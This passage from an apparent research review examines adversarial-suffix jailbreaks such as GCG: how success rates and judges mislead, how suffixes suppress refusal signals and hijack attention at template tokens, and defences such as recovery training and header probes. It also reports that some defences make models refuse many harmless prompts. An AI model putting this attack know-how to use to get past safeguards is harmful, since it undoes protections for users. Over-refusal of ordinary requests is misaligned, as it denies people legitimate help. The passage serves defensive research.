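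How much extra attempts raise the rate of harmful replies depends on how success is spread over the requests. Suppose two models each give harmful replies in 10% of single attempts. Model A does so 10% of the time on every request, while model B always complies with one request in ten and never with the others. With 50 independent attempts per request, model A gives at least one harmful reply on about 99.5% of requests, while model B still does so on only 10%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a related effect when they varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the replies are. The average single-attempt rate on 100 requests stayed mostly flat except at the highest temperatures, but the success probabilities of individual requests became far more varied.

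The system message matters too. When Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from Llama-2 7B, the model was still much safer with its default system message than without it. A system message could plausibly make a similar difference in a suffix test.

*HarmBench* (2024), a standard test for jailbreaks, reports that the number of tokens a model generates during evaluation drastically changes the success rate. Meade and colleagues stopped replies after 64 tokens. A cutoff like that can miss harmful instructions that follow a long introduction, or a late refusal.

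Test sets can also distort results. AdvBench has about 500 harmful requests, and 25 of them contain the word "bomb", so a suffix that happens to work on that subject is counted as successful many times. Meade and colleagues avoided this repetition by using a more varied subset, but their transfer test had only 25 requests, so each one counted for four percentage points. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging can together make it impossible to compare attacks and defences fairly.

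### How reliable are the judges?

In the AdvBench results from Tan and colleagues, phrase matching gave rates about 30 percentage points higher than GPT-4o did for both small models. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports that model judges can also be unreliable, doing little better than chance on the outputs of attacks.

The researchers attacked four open models with five methods, including GCG, on 100 requests from HarmBench. Of the 6,642 outputs that a first judge, StrongREJECT, flagged as harmful, human labelers rated only 1,437, or 22%, as harmful. (The paper swaps the percentages for harmful and harmless, but the counts and the distribution of ratings are clear.) On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, four other judges averaged somewhere between 53% and 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.

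To correct a success rate, the paper multiplies it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged outputs that are actually harmful. In one comparison, best-of-N had the highest reported rate but the lowest corrected rate. It tries many slightly altered versions of a request, which creates many opportunities for the judge to make a mistake. Another of the five methods uses a judge's score to guide the suffix search, so it can find text that the judge scores incorrectly.

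A second 2026 study seems to contradict these results. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judging methods with human labels on two datasets. The best method, JADES, splits a request into sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3% of replies in the first dataset and 95.2% in the second. HarmBench's classifier, one of the judges that did badly in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, agreed with them on 88.3% of replies in the first dataset.

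Much of the gap comes from which outputs people labelled. If a judge correctly clears 900 of 1,000 replies and flags the other 100, of which only 22 are harmful, its accuracy is 92.2%, but the measured attack success rate is 10% when the true rate is 2.2%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* looked only at the equivalent of those 100 flagged replies, so "coin flip" fairly describes how judges perform on outputs another judge has already flagged, but not how they perform in general.

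Selection probably isn't the whole explanation. Mu's second dataset also left out refusals, and 22% of its replies were successful jailbreaks, almost the same share as in the first. JailbreakBench's judge, one of the two weaker methods, still had a precision of 64.7% on this dataset. But no other judge had pre-selected those replies, and they all came from GPT-4o mini. Replies from small open models under attack may be more garbled and harder to assess. Mu also points out that each dataset came from the developers of one of the tested methods, who may share assumptions with its labellers.

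Automated judges can also miss successful jailbreaks. For the *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which tests deployed models, people labelled 600 replies and agreed with a panel of three automated evaluators on 89.0% of them. The panel wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless replies but missed 23.6% of the successful jailbreaks, and 33% of those in biology. Correcting for precision alone would make such an undercount worse. *A Coin Flip for Safety* can't estimate how many jailbreaks StrongREJECT missed, because nobody labelled the outputs it had cleared.

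Using several judges helps less than one might hope, because they can make the same mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found kinds of request on which the judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong. The study of Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 counted a jailbreak only when at least four of five models agreed. That rule is strict, but agreement among four models is weaker evidence than agreement among four independent judges.

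Some disagreement about whether an attack succeeded comes from different definitions of harmfulness rather than from error. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) treats harmfulness as something researchers can't observe directly and must define before they measure it. The labellers for *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted a willing attempt as harmful even if the instructions would fail in practice, while StrongREJECT scores how specific and convincing a reply is. A model that agrees to a harmful request but gets everything wrong is unsafe by the first standard and perhaps not by the second.

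### Why a failed search proves little

A working suffix proves that a model has a weakness. A failed search proves only that this search didn't find one. If $A(s)$ is the success rate of suffix $s$ and $\hat{s}$ is the suffix that the search returned, then

$$\max_{s} A(s) \;\ge\; A(\hat{s})$$

so every measured rate is a lower bound on the worst case, provided the judge is right. The gap can be large. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens there are $10^{50}$ possible ten-token suffixes, and a search tries a vanishing fraction of them.

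A search that misses working suffixes makes a model look more robust than it is. In 2023, Zou and colleagues searched for a separate suffix for each request and succeeded on 56% of requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat. Their single universal suffix then worked on 84% of new requests. If the two sets of requests were about equally difficult, the first search missed a working suffix for at least 28% of its requests.

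Results also vary between runs. When Meade and colleagues optimised three suffixes jointly on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat models, two produced no harmful replies from either model. The average over runs shows what an attacker can expect from one search, but a defender has to worry about the most effective suffix anyone finds, because others can copy it. Meade and colleagues say they do not claim that no transferable suffixes exist for preference-tuned models.

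GCG succeeded on 4.0% of AdvBench requests against GPT-OSS-20B, but Struppek and colleagues got harmful output from the same model on at least 99% of their requests by prefilling the final answer and skipping the reasoning. The tests used different requests, judges and numbers of attempts, but those differences are hardly enough to explain such a large gap. GCG's low success rate probably reflects how hard it was for a short search to get the model to start complying, and it provides very little evidence about what the model does once it has started.

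## What an adversarial suffix does inside the model

The prefilling comparison between GCG suffixes and random ones suggests that an adversarial suffix does more than make the model start its reply with an affirmative prefix. Experiments on the model's internals test this more directly.

### One suffix on one small model

Arditi and colleagues studied Qwen 1.8B Chat, the smallest of their 13 models. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each three times: alone, with an adversarial suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the refusal direction and the residual stream at the last token before the reply.

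The similarity was high for the plain requests. The adversarial suffix lowered it to about the level for harmless requests, but random suffixes left it high, so the drop isn't a side effect of adding meaningless text.

The researchers also examined the eight attention heads that write most strongly along the refusal direction when a request is harmful. These heads normally attend to the request. With the adversarial suffix, they attended to the suffix instead and wrote much less along that direction.

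All 128 adversarial runs used the same suffix, which Arditi and colleagues chose because it worked on many requests to this model. The experiment shows that this suffix acts consistently across requests, but it doesn't measure how much the effect varies between suffixes or models. The researchers acknowledge this limit.

The result also can't show whether the suffix works only by changing how the reply begins. The network computes the first token of the reply from the same vector that the researchers measured, and they had selected the refusal direction for its effect on that token. Any input that makes the model begin with "Sure" would probably weaken this direction, so a suffix that worked only in this way should produce the same drop.

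### Ten thousand suffixes per model

Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested the link with the refusal direction on a much larger scale. For each of four models, they ran 100 GCG searches on each of 100 harmful requests. They then tried every suffix on the 99 requests it was not made for, which gave 990,000 combinations per model. For each combination they measured the push, or how far the suffix moves the model's activation $h$ away from the refusal direction $r$:

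$$\text{push} = h_{\text{request}} \cdot r \;-\; h_{\text{request + suffix}} \cdot r$$

They also measured how strongly the request alone activates the refusal direction, and how much the suffix changes the activation at right angles to that direction. They then used a regression to estimate how each quantity relates to success. The table shows each coefficient as the factor by which the odds of success change when that quantity rises by one standard deviation and the other two are at their averages.

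| Model | Push away from refusal | Request's starting level | Change at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 21 | 0.28 | 1.3 |
| Vicuna-13B | 32 | 0.008 | 0.46 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 37 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.9 | 0.84 (not significant) | 1.7 |

The push is the strongest predictor of success in every model except Vicuna, where the starting level matters more. Changes at right angles to the push have smaller effects, which help the attack in two models and hinder it in the other two. In the regression, these quantities and their interactions account for 19% of the variation in success in Llama-3.2-1B, compared with 50% to 69% in the other models.

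The first two columns may reflect a single effect. The amount of the refusal direction that remains after the suffix is the starting level minus the push. If success depended only on that remainder, a larger push would help the attack and a higher starting level would hinder it, which is the pattern in the table.

These results extend the suppression finding from one suffix to thousands, but they are correlations. Ball and colleagues also reworded requests to test whether moving them towards the refusal direction made attacks less successful. Attacks became only slightly less successful, with correlations of −0.08 in Qwen and −0.18 in Llama 3.2.

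In *Optimizing Against Safety Representations*, Cakar, Guan and Kehe (2026) used adversarial suffixes to probe Llama-2-7B-Chat. They found signs that refusal is spread across many layers and token positions, though they say their optimisation method could also explain the pattern.

### Testing the account with the opening held fixed

The probability of a harmful reply to request $x$ with suffix $s$ can be split by how the reply opens:

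$$P(\text{harm} \mid x, s) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid x, s)\; P(\text{harm} \mid x, s, o)$$

where $o$ runs over the possible openings. On the purely indirect account, the suffix affects only the first factor. Once the opening is in place, the chance of harm should be the same whatever the suffix does. Prefilling fixes $o$, so researchers can then interfere with the suffix and see whether the outcome changes.

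Ben-Tov and colleagues did this on Gemma2-2B, using the 1,200 suffixes and 741 requests from their universality tests, which combine into nearly 900,000 prompts. The suffixes are less varied than their number suggests because they came from only 300 searches, and the researchers took the additional ones from intermediate steps.

Only attention moves information between token positions, so the researchers could stop one group of later tokens at a time from reading the suffix directly. They did this in every layer for 1,000 successful attacks. Almost every attack failed when they blocked attention from the template tokens to the suffix, but attacks failed only occasionally when they blocked it from other tokens, such as the opening words of the reply.

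That first result is still compatible with the indirect account, because cutting the route to the template tokens also stops the model from starting its reply with agreement. Ben-Tov and colleagues repeated the test with the start of the reply fixed. Almost every attack still failed when the reply began with "Sure" or with neutral tokens such as white space or punctuation. When they supplied the whole affirmative prefix, cutting the route still made more than 60% of the attacks fail for most suffixes.

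This is strong evidence against the purely indirect account. If the suffix mattered only by producing the opening, the cut should have made no difference, because the opening was the same either way.

A likely explanation is that every token in the reply can attend to the template tokens. If information from the suffix can't reach the template tokens, they draw mainly on the harmful request, and their vectors probably carry a refusal signal again. The model can then refuse even after "Sure, here is". If information from the suffix does reach them, it weakens the refusal signal, which affects the whole reply.

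The opening still matters, because some attacks worked after the cut when the full prefix was in place, but almost none did without it. A suffix therefore seems both to make the model start by agreeing and to make it less likely to refuse afterwards.

Blocking attention in every layer is a drastic change that could have made attacks fail by damaging the output. The other cuts partly control for this, since they were just as drastic but rarely affected whether attacks worked.

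### Restoring failed attacks

In the reverse test, Ben-Tov and colleagues paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones on the same requests. They recorded what attention added at the template tokens in each successful run and inserted it into the failed run, which made most of the failed attacks succeed. Doing the same at the reply's tokens as well raised the success rate slightly more, with most of that gain coming from the first few tokens.

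The two runs in each pair contained the same request, so the difference between them must have come from their suffixes. That difference may include more than information from the suffix itself, because a suffix can also change how much information from the request reaches the template tokens. The transplant would also make an affirmative opening more likely, so this test doesn't separate the two accounts as the blocking test does. It does show that the change at a few template tokens is usually enough.

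Ben-Tov and colleagues call the mechanism shallow, meaning that it depends on a few positions just before the reply, and link it to the claim by Qi and colleagues that safety alignment is shallow. However, the mechanism's effect lasts beyond the opening of the reply, as the blocking test with a full affirmative prefix showed.

### The dominance score

To measure how strongly a suffix controls the template tokens, Ben-Tov and colleagues looked at the last one. In each layer, attention adds a vector $a$ to the residual stream there. This vector is the sum of contributions $a_i$ from the tokens up to and including that position. The dominance score of a group of tokens $T$ is

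$$D_T = \frac{\big(\sum_{i \in T} a_i\big) \cdot a}{\|a\|^2}$$

The score is the group's share of attention's output, measured along the direction of that output. For example, suppose the suffix contributes $(3, 1)$, the request $(-1, 1)$ and the template $(2, 0)$. The total is $(4, 2)$, and the scores are 0.7 for the suffix, −0.1 for the request and 0.4 for the template. Scores for all the tokens add up to 1, but a group has a negative score if its contribution points partly opposite to the total.

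The researchers compared GCG suffixes with five other kinds of added text on 30 harmful requests:

- random characters or words
- irrelevant facts
- instructions about style
- forceful instructions to begin with something harmless, such as a greeting
- forceful instructions to begin by agreeing to the request

The dominance of GCG suffixes was more than 1.5 times that of the other kinds, averaged over the upper half of the layers. The most useful comparison is with the last kind, an explicit request for the affirmative prefix that GCG is optimized to produce. This request is also a known jailbreak, but it dominated the template tokens less than GCG suffixes did.

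The request's contribution shrank as the suffix's grew. In one example, the request's influence on the last template token gradually disappeared after about layer 7, and the suffix dominated after layer 15. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. Arditi and colleagues saw a similar shift of attention in eight heads, while Ben-Tov and colleagues measured the effect over all the heads in a layer.

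The score measures how much a suffix contributes, but not what the contribution means. It also covers only attention. In the experiments by Weng and colleagues, attention influenced refusal largely through later MLPs, so a full account of a suffix would also have to trace its effect through them. Ben-Tov and colleagues name both gaps as open questions.

### Dominance and universality

Dominance helps explain why some suffixes are more universal than others. Ben-Tov and colleagues averaged the dominance of each of 350 suffixes over a set of requests. In layer 20 of Gemma2-2B, this average had a rank correlation of 0.55 with universality. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation was 0.62 at layer 21, based on 100 suffixes. Dominance in the first and last layers of Gemma2 showed no such relationship.

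The pattern held even when the researchers looked only at cases where the model refused. Strong suffixes therefore measurably affect the network's internals even when they fail, so dominance is more than a by-product of a successful attack.

Ben-Tov and colleagues describe hijacking as an essential property of highly universal suffixes. The most universal suffixes all had high dominance, but the correlation of 0.55 between dominance and universality leaves much of the variation unexplained, and some high-dominance suffixes were not very universal. When the researchers adjusted the search to favour hijacking, average universality rose from 11% to 21% in Gemma2 and from 2% to 9% in Llama 3.1, but only from 35% to 39% in Qwen2.5. This is better evidence of a causal link than the correlation, though the link is stronger in some models than in others.

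### Weakening the route

If attacks depend on this route, weakening it should protect the model. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the attention links from the user's message to the template tokens and reduced the strongest 1% to a tenth of their strength. The method doesn't require retraining the model, detecting a suffix, or locating where the suffix starts. The table shows the results in percent.

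| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | MMLU before | MMLU after | AlpacaEval before | AlpacaEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60.0 | 9.3 | 56.7 | 55.7 | 65.6 | 63.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0 | 16.3 | 57.5 | 56.9 | 35.2 | 34.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0 | 23.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 | 54.3 | 52.7 |

MMLU tests general knowledge, and AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to a reference model's. Scores on both fell by no more than 2.2 points, while attack success fell by more than half in every model.

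The first column shows 60% because the researchers built each test set of 1,500 prompts from 60% successful attacks, 20% failed ones and 20% borderline ones. Only the change from that figure is informative, since the 60% itself doesn't measure how vulnerable the models are.

The result supports the proposed mechanism, but it is weaker evidence about security. The suffixes came from searches against unprotected models, and an attacker who knew about the change could search for a suffix that works despite it. The two usefulness tests also don't measure how often the model refuses harmless requests that sound harmful.

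### Harm features and refusal features

Sparse autoencoders give a more detailed view of what a suffix suppresses. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) searched for features that affect refusal in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. They classified a feature as a refusal feature if it mattered for all seven categories of harm they studied, and as a harm feature if it mattered for only some. Because this sorts features by how widely they apply, the labels only approximately describe what the features represent.

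Suppressing the harm features roughly halved the activity of the refusal features in both models. Suppressing a far larger random set of features reduced it by 5% in Gemma and 19% in Llama. Harm features therefore appear to drive refusal features, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding of separate harmfulness and refusal signals.

Yeo and colleagues used readable suffixes that present the request as fiction or satire, because GCG did not work on either model they tested. The suffixes cut refusal-feature activity by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama. In one Gemma example, one word that marked the request as fictional caused a large part of the drop. After that word, also suppressing the harm features made little further difference.

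The word may interfere with the same pathway as the harm features, or the refusal features may have had little activity left to lose. Either way, the result concerns readable suffixes and may not hold for the gibberish that GCG produces. Ben-Tov and colleagues did find working GCG suffixes for the instruction-tuned versions of both models, so the failure probably had more to do with the search than with the models.

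In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) studied how GCG suffixes change a model's activations. They built 1,036 concept directions from pairs of stories, one expressing a concept and the other its opposite. They then took the activation at the last template token, before the model writes anything, and measured which directions it moved along most when they added a suffix. In Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, suffixes moved this activation towards concepts such as generating harmful content and disclosing secrets.

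Since the model was about to comply, a shift towards "harmful-content generation" may just reflect the coming reply rather than cause it. The researchers therefore steered the models against the shifted directions during generation. The table shows the mean harmfulness score, from 0 to 1, on AdvBench requests with GCG suffixes.

| Model | No steering | Random directions | Shifted safety directions |
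|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.377 | 0.079 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.340 | 0.332 | 0.201 |

Steering against the chosen directions worked better than steering in random ones, so these directions affect the outcome. In Qwen, even random steering removed more than a quarter of the harmfulness, which suggests that some suffixes are easy to disrupt. With steering, the models refused at most 0.6% of ordinary harmless requests. Scherbakov and colleagues warn that a strong reading on one direction may come from a related concept, so the concept names only suggest what the mechanism might be.

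### Do other jailbreaks work the same way?

In July 2026, *HARC*, the paper on coupling the harmfulness and refusal directions, compared how three readable attacks affect those directions in Llama-3.1-8B. The attacks were a role-play persona, a rewording by a second model, and a request disguised as a programming task. The table shows the state of both directions before the reply begins.

| Input | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction |
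|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | active | active |
| Persona | active | suppressed |
| Rewording | suppressed | active |
| Request disguised as code | suppressed | suppressed |

The rewording result doesn't fit *HARC*'s own summary that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction, because the model complied while that direction was active. The table describes layer 27 of 32, which is in the last fifth of the network. Arditi and colleagues had excluded that fifth because directions there may only promote particular words. A refusal signal this late may therefore be a poor predictor of whether the model will refuse.

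The pattern was also less clear in Qwen2.5-7B, where the persona and rewording attacks both left the two directions moderately to highly active, and only the code attack looked like a harmless request.

The model seemed to recognise harm again once it was writing its reply. During harmful replies to the persona and rewording attacks, a harmfulness direction computed from reply tokens was about as active as in other harmful text. For the code attack, it was only moderately active. *HARC* interprets this as the model recognising harmful content while producing it. But the direction came from comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so it could be active because of the text's subject, even if the model doesn't judge the text unacceptable.

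*HARC* did not test GCG suffixes because Arditi and colleagues had already analysed them. That analysis covered only one suffix and only the refusal direction, so it does not show how suffixes affect harm recognition. Arditi and colleagues note an apparent conflict with *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023), which found that suffixes barely change a model's representation of harmfulness. The two findings are compatible if harmfulness and refusal are separate signals.

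Tokens can't attend to later ones, so a suffix can't change the vectors at the request's own tokens or any harm signal they carry. The suffix can only change how much of that signal reaches the template tokens, and the request's low dominance scores suggest that little of it does. Rewording a request or disguising it as code changes the request's own tokens, so these attacks can prevent the harm signal from forming.

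## Methods that make refusal last beyond the opening

Developers can train a model to recover from a harmful opening, or check its reply while the model is still writing. Most published methods work well against the attack they were built for but less consistently against others. Some also make the model refuse many more harmless requests.

### Recovery training

Qi and colleagues argued that safety data lacks examples in which a refusal follows harmful text, so they wrote some. Their method, recovery training, works as follows:

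1. Take a harmful request $x$, a harmful answer $h$ and a refusal $r$.
2. Pick a cut point $k$. Half the time $k$ is 0, and otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100.
3. Show the model the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful answer.
4. Train the model to write the whole refusal from that point.

The harmful tokens serve only as context and add nothing to the loss, so the model doesn't learn to write them. When $k$ is 0, the example is an ordinary refusal. The full loss has a second part for harmless requests:

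$$L(\theta) = \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[-\log \pi_\theta(y' \mid x')\big]$$

Here $x'$ is a harmless instruction from Alpaca and $y'$ is the reply the model gave before this training. The second term therefore trains the model to keep answering ordinary requests as it did before. Qi and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 and used 256 triplets.

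In the training text, a set of instructions breaks off mid-step, and "I cannot fulfill your request" follows with no transition.

Qi and colleagues applied the method to the finished Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table shows attack success rates in percent.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1 | 2.8 |
| Prefilling, 10 tokens | 51.5 | 2.9 |
| Prefilling, 20 tokens | 56.1 | 3.4 |
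| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0 | 4.5 |
| Varied sampling, HEx-PHI | 54.9 | 11.3 |
| Varied sampling, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3 | 1.0 |
| GCG, HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |

The KL divergence from the base model also rose sharply at the later tokens of harmful answers. The model's AlpacaEval score fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%.

Recovery examples also help with preference training. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) reports that these examples made DPO models much more resistant to prefilling, and that models trained without them tended to become more vulnerable as the prefix grew. DPO was still less effective than supervised training on safe replies, which fits its focus on the margin between two replies. Giving extra weight to words such as "cannot" that mark the turn from harmful text to refusal improved robustness further.

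### Why suffixes get through more often

On the same HEx-PHI requests, recovery training cut the success rate of five-token prefilling by more than 90%, to at most 4.5%, but cut GCG's only by half, to 18.4%. If suffixes worked only through the opening of the response, GCG's success rate should have fallen to about the same level as prefilling's.

The comparison is rough because the openings in the two tests were not identical. But it agrees with the blocking experiments by Ben-Tov and colleagues, in which a suffix kept weakening refusal after the opening was in place. Recovery training pairs harmful openings with requests that have no suffix, so it never trains the model to recover while a suffix is acting on the template tokens. Reducing attention to the suffix, as Ben-Tov and colleagues did, addresses that effect more directly.

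### One defence, very different GCG results

Other groups have since run GCG against Llama-2-7B-Chat with recovery training. Coalson and Hong (2026) did so in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, using recovery training as a baseline for their own method. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Study | Test requests | Original model | With recovery training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | HEx-PHI | 36.5 | 18.4 |
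| Qi and colleagues | AdvBench | 65.6 | 19.0 |
| *Any-Depth Alignment* | AdvBench | 72.0 | 34.0 |
| *Any-Depth Alignment* | JailbreakBench | 68.0 | 29.0 |
| Coalson and Hong | HarmBench and AdvBench | 58.0 | 3.5 |
| Bach and colleagues | AdvBench | 51.0 | 1.6 |

The choice of requests can't explain the range, because three of the studies used AdvBench and got 1.6%, 19.0% and 34.0%.

The figure from Bach and colleagues, 1.6 ± 3.6, is less precise than it looks. The original model's rate was 51.0 ± 42.9, a spread which suggests that some suffixes worked on nearly every request and others on almost none. Five runs would give exactly 1.6 ± 3.6 if four never succeeded and the fifth succeeded on 8% of requests. If that is what happened, the low average depends on only five searches, and one more successful search could have raised it a lot.

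A low figure may also reflect a weak attack, since a suffix optimised on the original model may fail on the retrained one simply because the weights have changed. That can't be the whole explanation, because Coalson and Hong ran the suffix search directly against each retrained model and still got only 3.5%.

The judging method probably explains part of the highest figure. *Any-Depth Alignment* counts an attack as successful if it triggers no refusal, so a garbled or irrelevant reply counts against the model. Coalson and Hong used HarmBench's classifier, which checks for harmful content. In the GCG tests by Tan and colleagues, phrase matching also gave much higher rates than a model judge. But Qi and colleagues used GPT-4 as their judge and still found 19.0% on AdvBench, so the judging method doesn't explain everything either.

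The rest probably comes from how long and how often each group searched, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this. All of the studies found that recovery training makes GCG less successful. The higher success rates matter more to a developer, because a failed search is only weak evidence that no working suffix exists.

### What recovery training costs

Recovery training lowered AlpacaEval scores only slightly, so it seemed to make models hardly less helpful. Coalson and Hong applied it to five models and also measured how many of 50 harmless XSTest prompts each model answered.

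| Model | GCG success before | After | XSTest answered before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 58.0% | 3.5% | 72% | 30% |
| Llama-3-8B | 17.5% | 8.5% | 98% | 26% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 59.5% | 8.0% | 98% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 40.0% | 23.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.0% | 43.0% | 94% | 98% |

The three models that ended with GCG attack success rates below 10% also began refusing most of the harmless prompts. The two that kept answering harmless prompts remained fairly easy to attack. Some of the protection against suffixes may therefore come from the models refusing anything that sounds dangerous. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality with a maximum of 10, fell from 6.4 to 3.8 for Llama-3-8B but stayed at 6.8 for Gemma-2-9B.

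Coalson and Hong tested a rival to their own method, using the rival's recommended settings. Settings developed for Llama 2 may suit other models badly, and a developer who tuned them could probably find a better balance. Still, *Any-Depth Alignment* reports the same contrast. Recovery training made Llama 2 more robust but also increased its over-refusal, while Gemma-2-9B refused no more XSTest prompts than before and remained vulnerable to most attacks.

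### Prefixes of hundreds or thousands of tokens

Recovery training uses cut points of up to 100 tokens. *Any-Depth Alignment* tested models with prefixes of up to 2,500 tokens. To make these prefixes, the researchers fine-tuned a GPT model until it answered every harmful request in four test sets, with answers averaging over 3,500 tokens. They then used the first part of each answer as a prefix for other models. A model passed if a refusal phrase appeared in its next 50 tokens.

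A prefix of 25 tokens reduced refusal on AdvBench from nearly 100% to below 10% in models without extra training, including gpt-oss. The refusal rate of Claude Sonnet 4, released in May 2025, fell below 25% with a prefix of 100 tokens.

Recovery training delayed the decline in refusals but did not prevent it. With 500 tokens prefilled, models with this training still refused about 40% of the time on average. Gemma-2-9B refused 47% to 61% of the time, depending on the test set, compared with at most 1.3% without the training. The effect therefore extends to five times the depth seen in training, but not reliably. Lyu and colleagues saw a similar decline at shorter lengths. They always used 50 harmful tokens in training, and prefilling then succeeded 3.8% of the time with 25 tokens and 20.9% with 100.

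*Any-Depth Alignment* calls this an arms race between the depth of the training and the depth of the attack. The longest prefixes are not very realistic as attacks, because someone who has 2,500 tokens of a harmful answer already has most of what they wanted. They are more useful for testing whether a model has learned to stop harmful text in general or only near the start. Against Claude Sonnet 4, though, generic prefixes of 100 to 200 tokens were enough, and those are easy to write.

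### The harm signal at a reinserted header

The paper's defence uses the assistant header. If software inserts another one in the middle of a harmful reply, the model often refuses.

The defence probably works because the new header makes the model treat the harmful text as a finished message and start another one. The next token is then the first token of a reply, where safety training had most of its effect. The defence can therefore work even on a shallowly aligned model, by giving it another chance to refuse where it is most likely to do so. Kimi K3's formatting code did much the same by accident.

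To study the effect inside the network, the researchers collected harmless and harmful replies, stopping every 25 tokens to insert a header and record the activation at one of the header's tokens. A linear probe on these activations separated harmful from harmless replies with more than 99.5% accuracy in every model family tested. Probes on the last token of the reply itself did consistently worse. The word that names the assistant's role often gave the clearest signal, while a plain line break gave a much weaker one.

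Harmful and harmless cases overlapped just after the request. As the reply grew, they became easier to tell apart at an inserted header but harder to tell apart at the last reply token. Information about harm accumulates in the context, and the model seems to gather it at the header.

The probe's near-perfect scores on long prefixes may somewhat overstate how well it detects harmful content, because it could do well by recognising the altered GPT model's writing style. According to the paper's appendix, that model wrote the harmful replies in the training data, while the harmless ones came from two public collections. The long-prefix test uses text from the same kind of source. Style can't be the whole explanation, because the probe also caught harmful replies that other models wrote under attack and rarely flagged their harmless ones.

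### Two checks during generation

*Any-Depth Alignment* uses this in two defences that leave the model's weights unchanged. In the first, called rethinking, the software pauses at intervals, for example every 100 tokens, and makes a temporary copy of the reply. It adds a header to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 more tokens. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software ends the reply with the refusal. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original reply.

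The second defence adds a header in the same way, then reads the activation at the header without generating any text. If the linear probe classifies that activation as harmful, the defence stops the reply.

The table gives percentages for Gemma-2-9B. The first two columns of numbers show refusals with 500 harmful tokens in place. The last column shows refusals or false alarms on harmless XSTest prompts.

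| Defence | AdvBench | HEx-PHI | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 |
| Recovery training | 58.1 | 47.0 | 12.8 |
| Asking the model whether its reply was harmful | 99.2 | 95.0 | 20.6 |
| Rethinking | 90.8 | 79.2 | 6.2 |
| Header probe | 100.0 | 99.7 | 0.4 |

The probe's 0.4% counts only its own false alarms, not the model's ordinary refusals, so it doesn't mean that the complete system refuses fewer harmless prompts than the original model. Even so, 0.4% is impressive for a check that runs repeatedly. If each check had an independent 0.5% chance of a false alarm, 40 checks would stop 18% of harmless replies. On seven ordinary benchmarks, including mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the probe flagged at most 1.8% of Gemma's answers.

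How well Rethinking works depends on how well the model already refuses. On AdvBench, it cut the average success rate of GCG and three attacks that reword the request from 72.0% to 7.5% for Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 98.0% to 60.0% for Ministral-8B. The probe cut the rate to 2.0% for both models, so Ministral seems to represent harm well even when it fails to refuse. The paper's abstract puts the average success of such attacks below 3%, but Qwen2.5-7B averaged 5.0% with the probe, and GCG alone succeeded 16.0% of the time.

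Rethinking also works without access to the model's internals. For Claude Sonnet 4, the researchers added an extra assistant message after the harmful prefix, which raised refusals to at least 90% at every depth. The probe needs the model's activations, which commercial APIs generally don't provide, though the provider could run it. The probe adds about 25 milliseconds per check, however long the reply is, because it reuses the model's existing computations. A separate guard model took almost 500 milliseconds on a reply of 10,000 tokens.

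Fine-tuning affects the probe less than it affects recovery training. On Gemma-2-9B, 50 steps of harmless fine-tuning cut the recovery-trained model's refusal rate after 100 harmful tokens from 90% to 10%, while the probe still caught more than 99% after 1,000 steps. The probe was less dependable against AutoDAN, a method that searches for readable jailbreak prompts, which succeeded 50% of the time on the same model after 500 steps.

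None of the reported attacks was optimised to fool the probe. An attacker could search for a suffix that leads to harmful text and also makes the activation at an inserted header look harmless. Suffixes already change activations at the first set of template tokens, and later headers can also attend to the suffix. The harmful text between the suffix and those headers may make the search harder, though how much harder would have to be tested.

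The researchers say the defence can't protect a model that users run themselves, since users can then switch the checks off. It suits a provider that controls the software around the model. A few harmful tokens may also reach the user before a check stops the reply.

### Training on the worst position

Recovery training always puts the harmful text at the start of the reply. Lyu and colleagues showed that harmful text inserted inside a refusal is just as effective against an ordinary model, so they also put harmful text there in their training examples.

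For each example, they take 50 tokens of a harmful answer and insert them at 32 random positions in a refusal. They score every resulting partial reply $\tau$ by how strongly the current model favours continuing the harm over refusing:

$$\Phi(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\log \pi_\theta(h_{\text{next}} \mid \tau) \;-\; \max_{c}\,\frac{1}{|c|}\log \pi_\theta(c \mid \tau)$$

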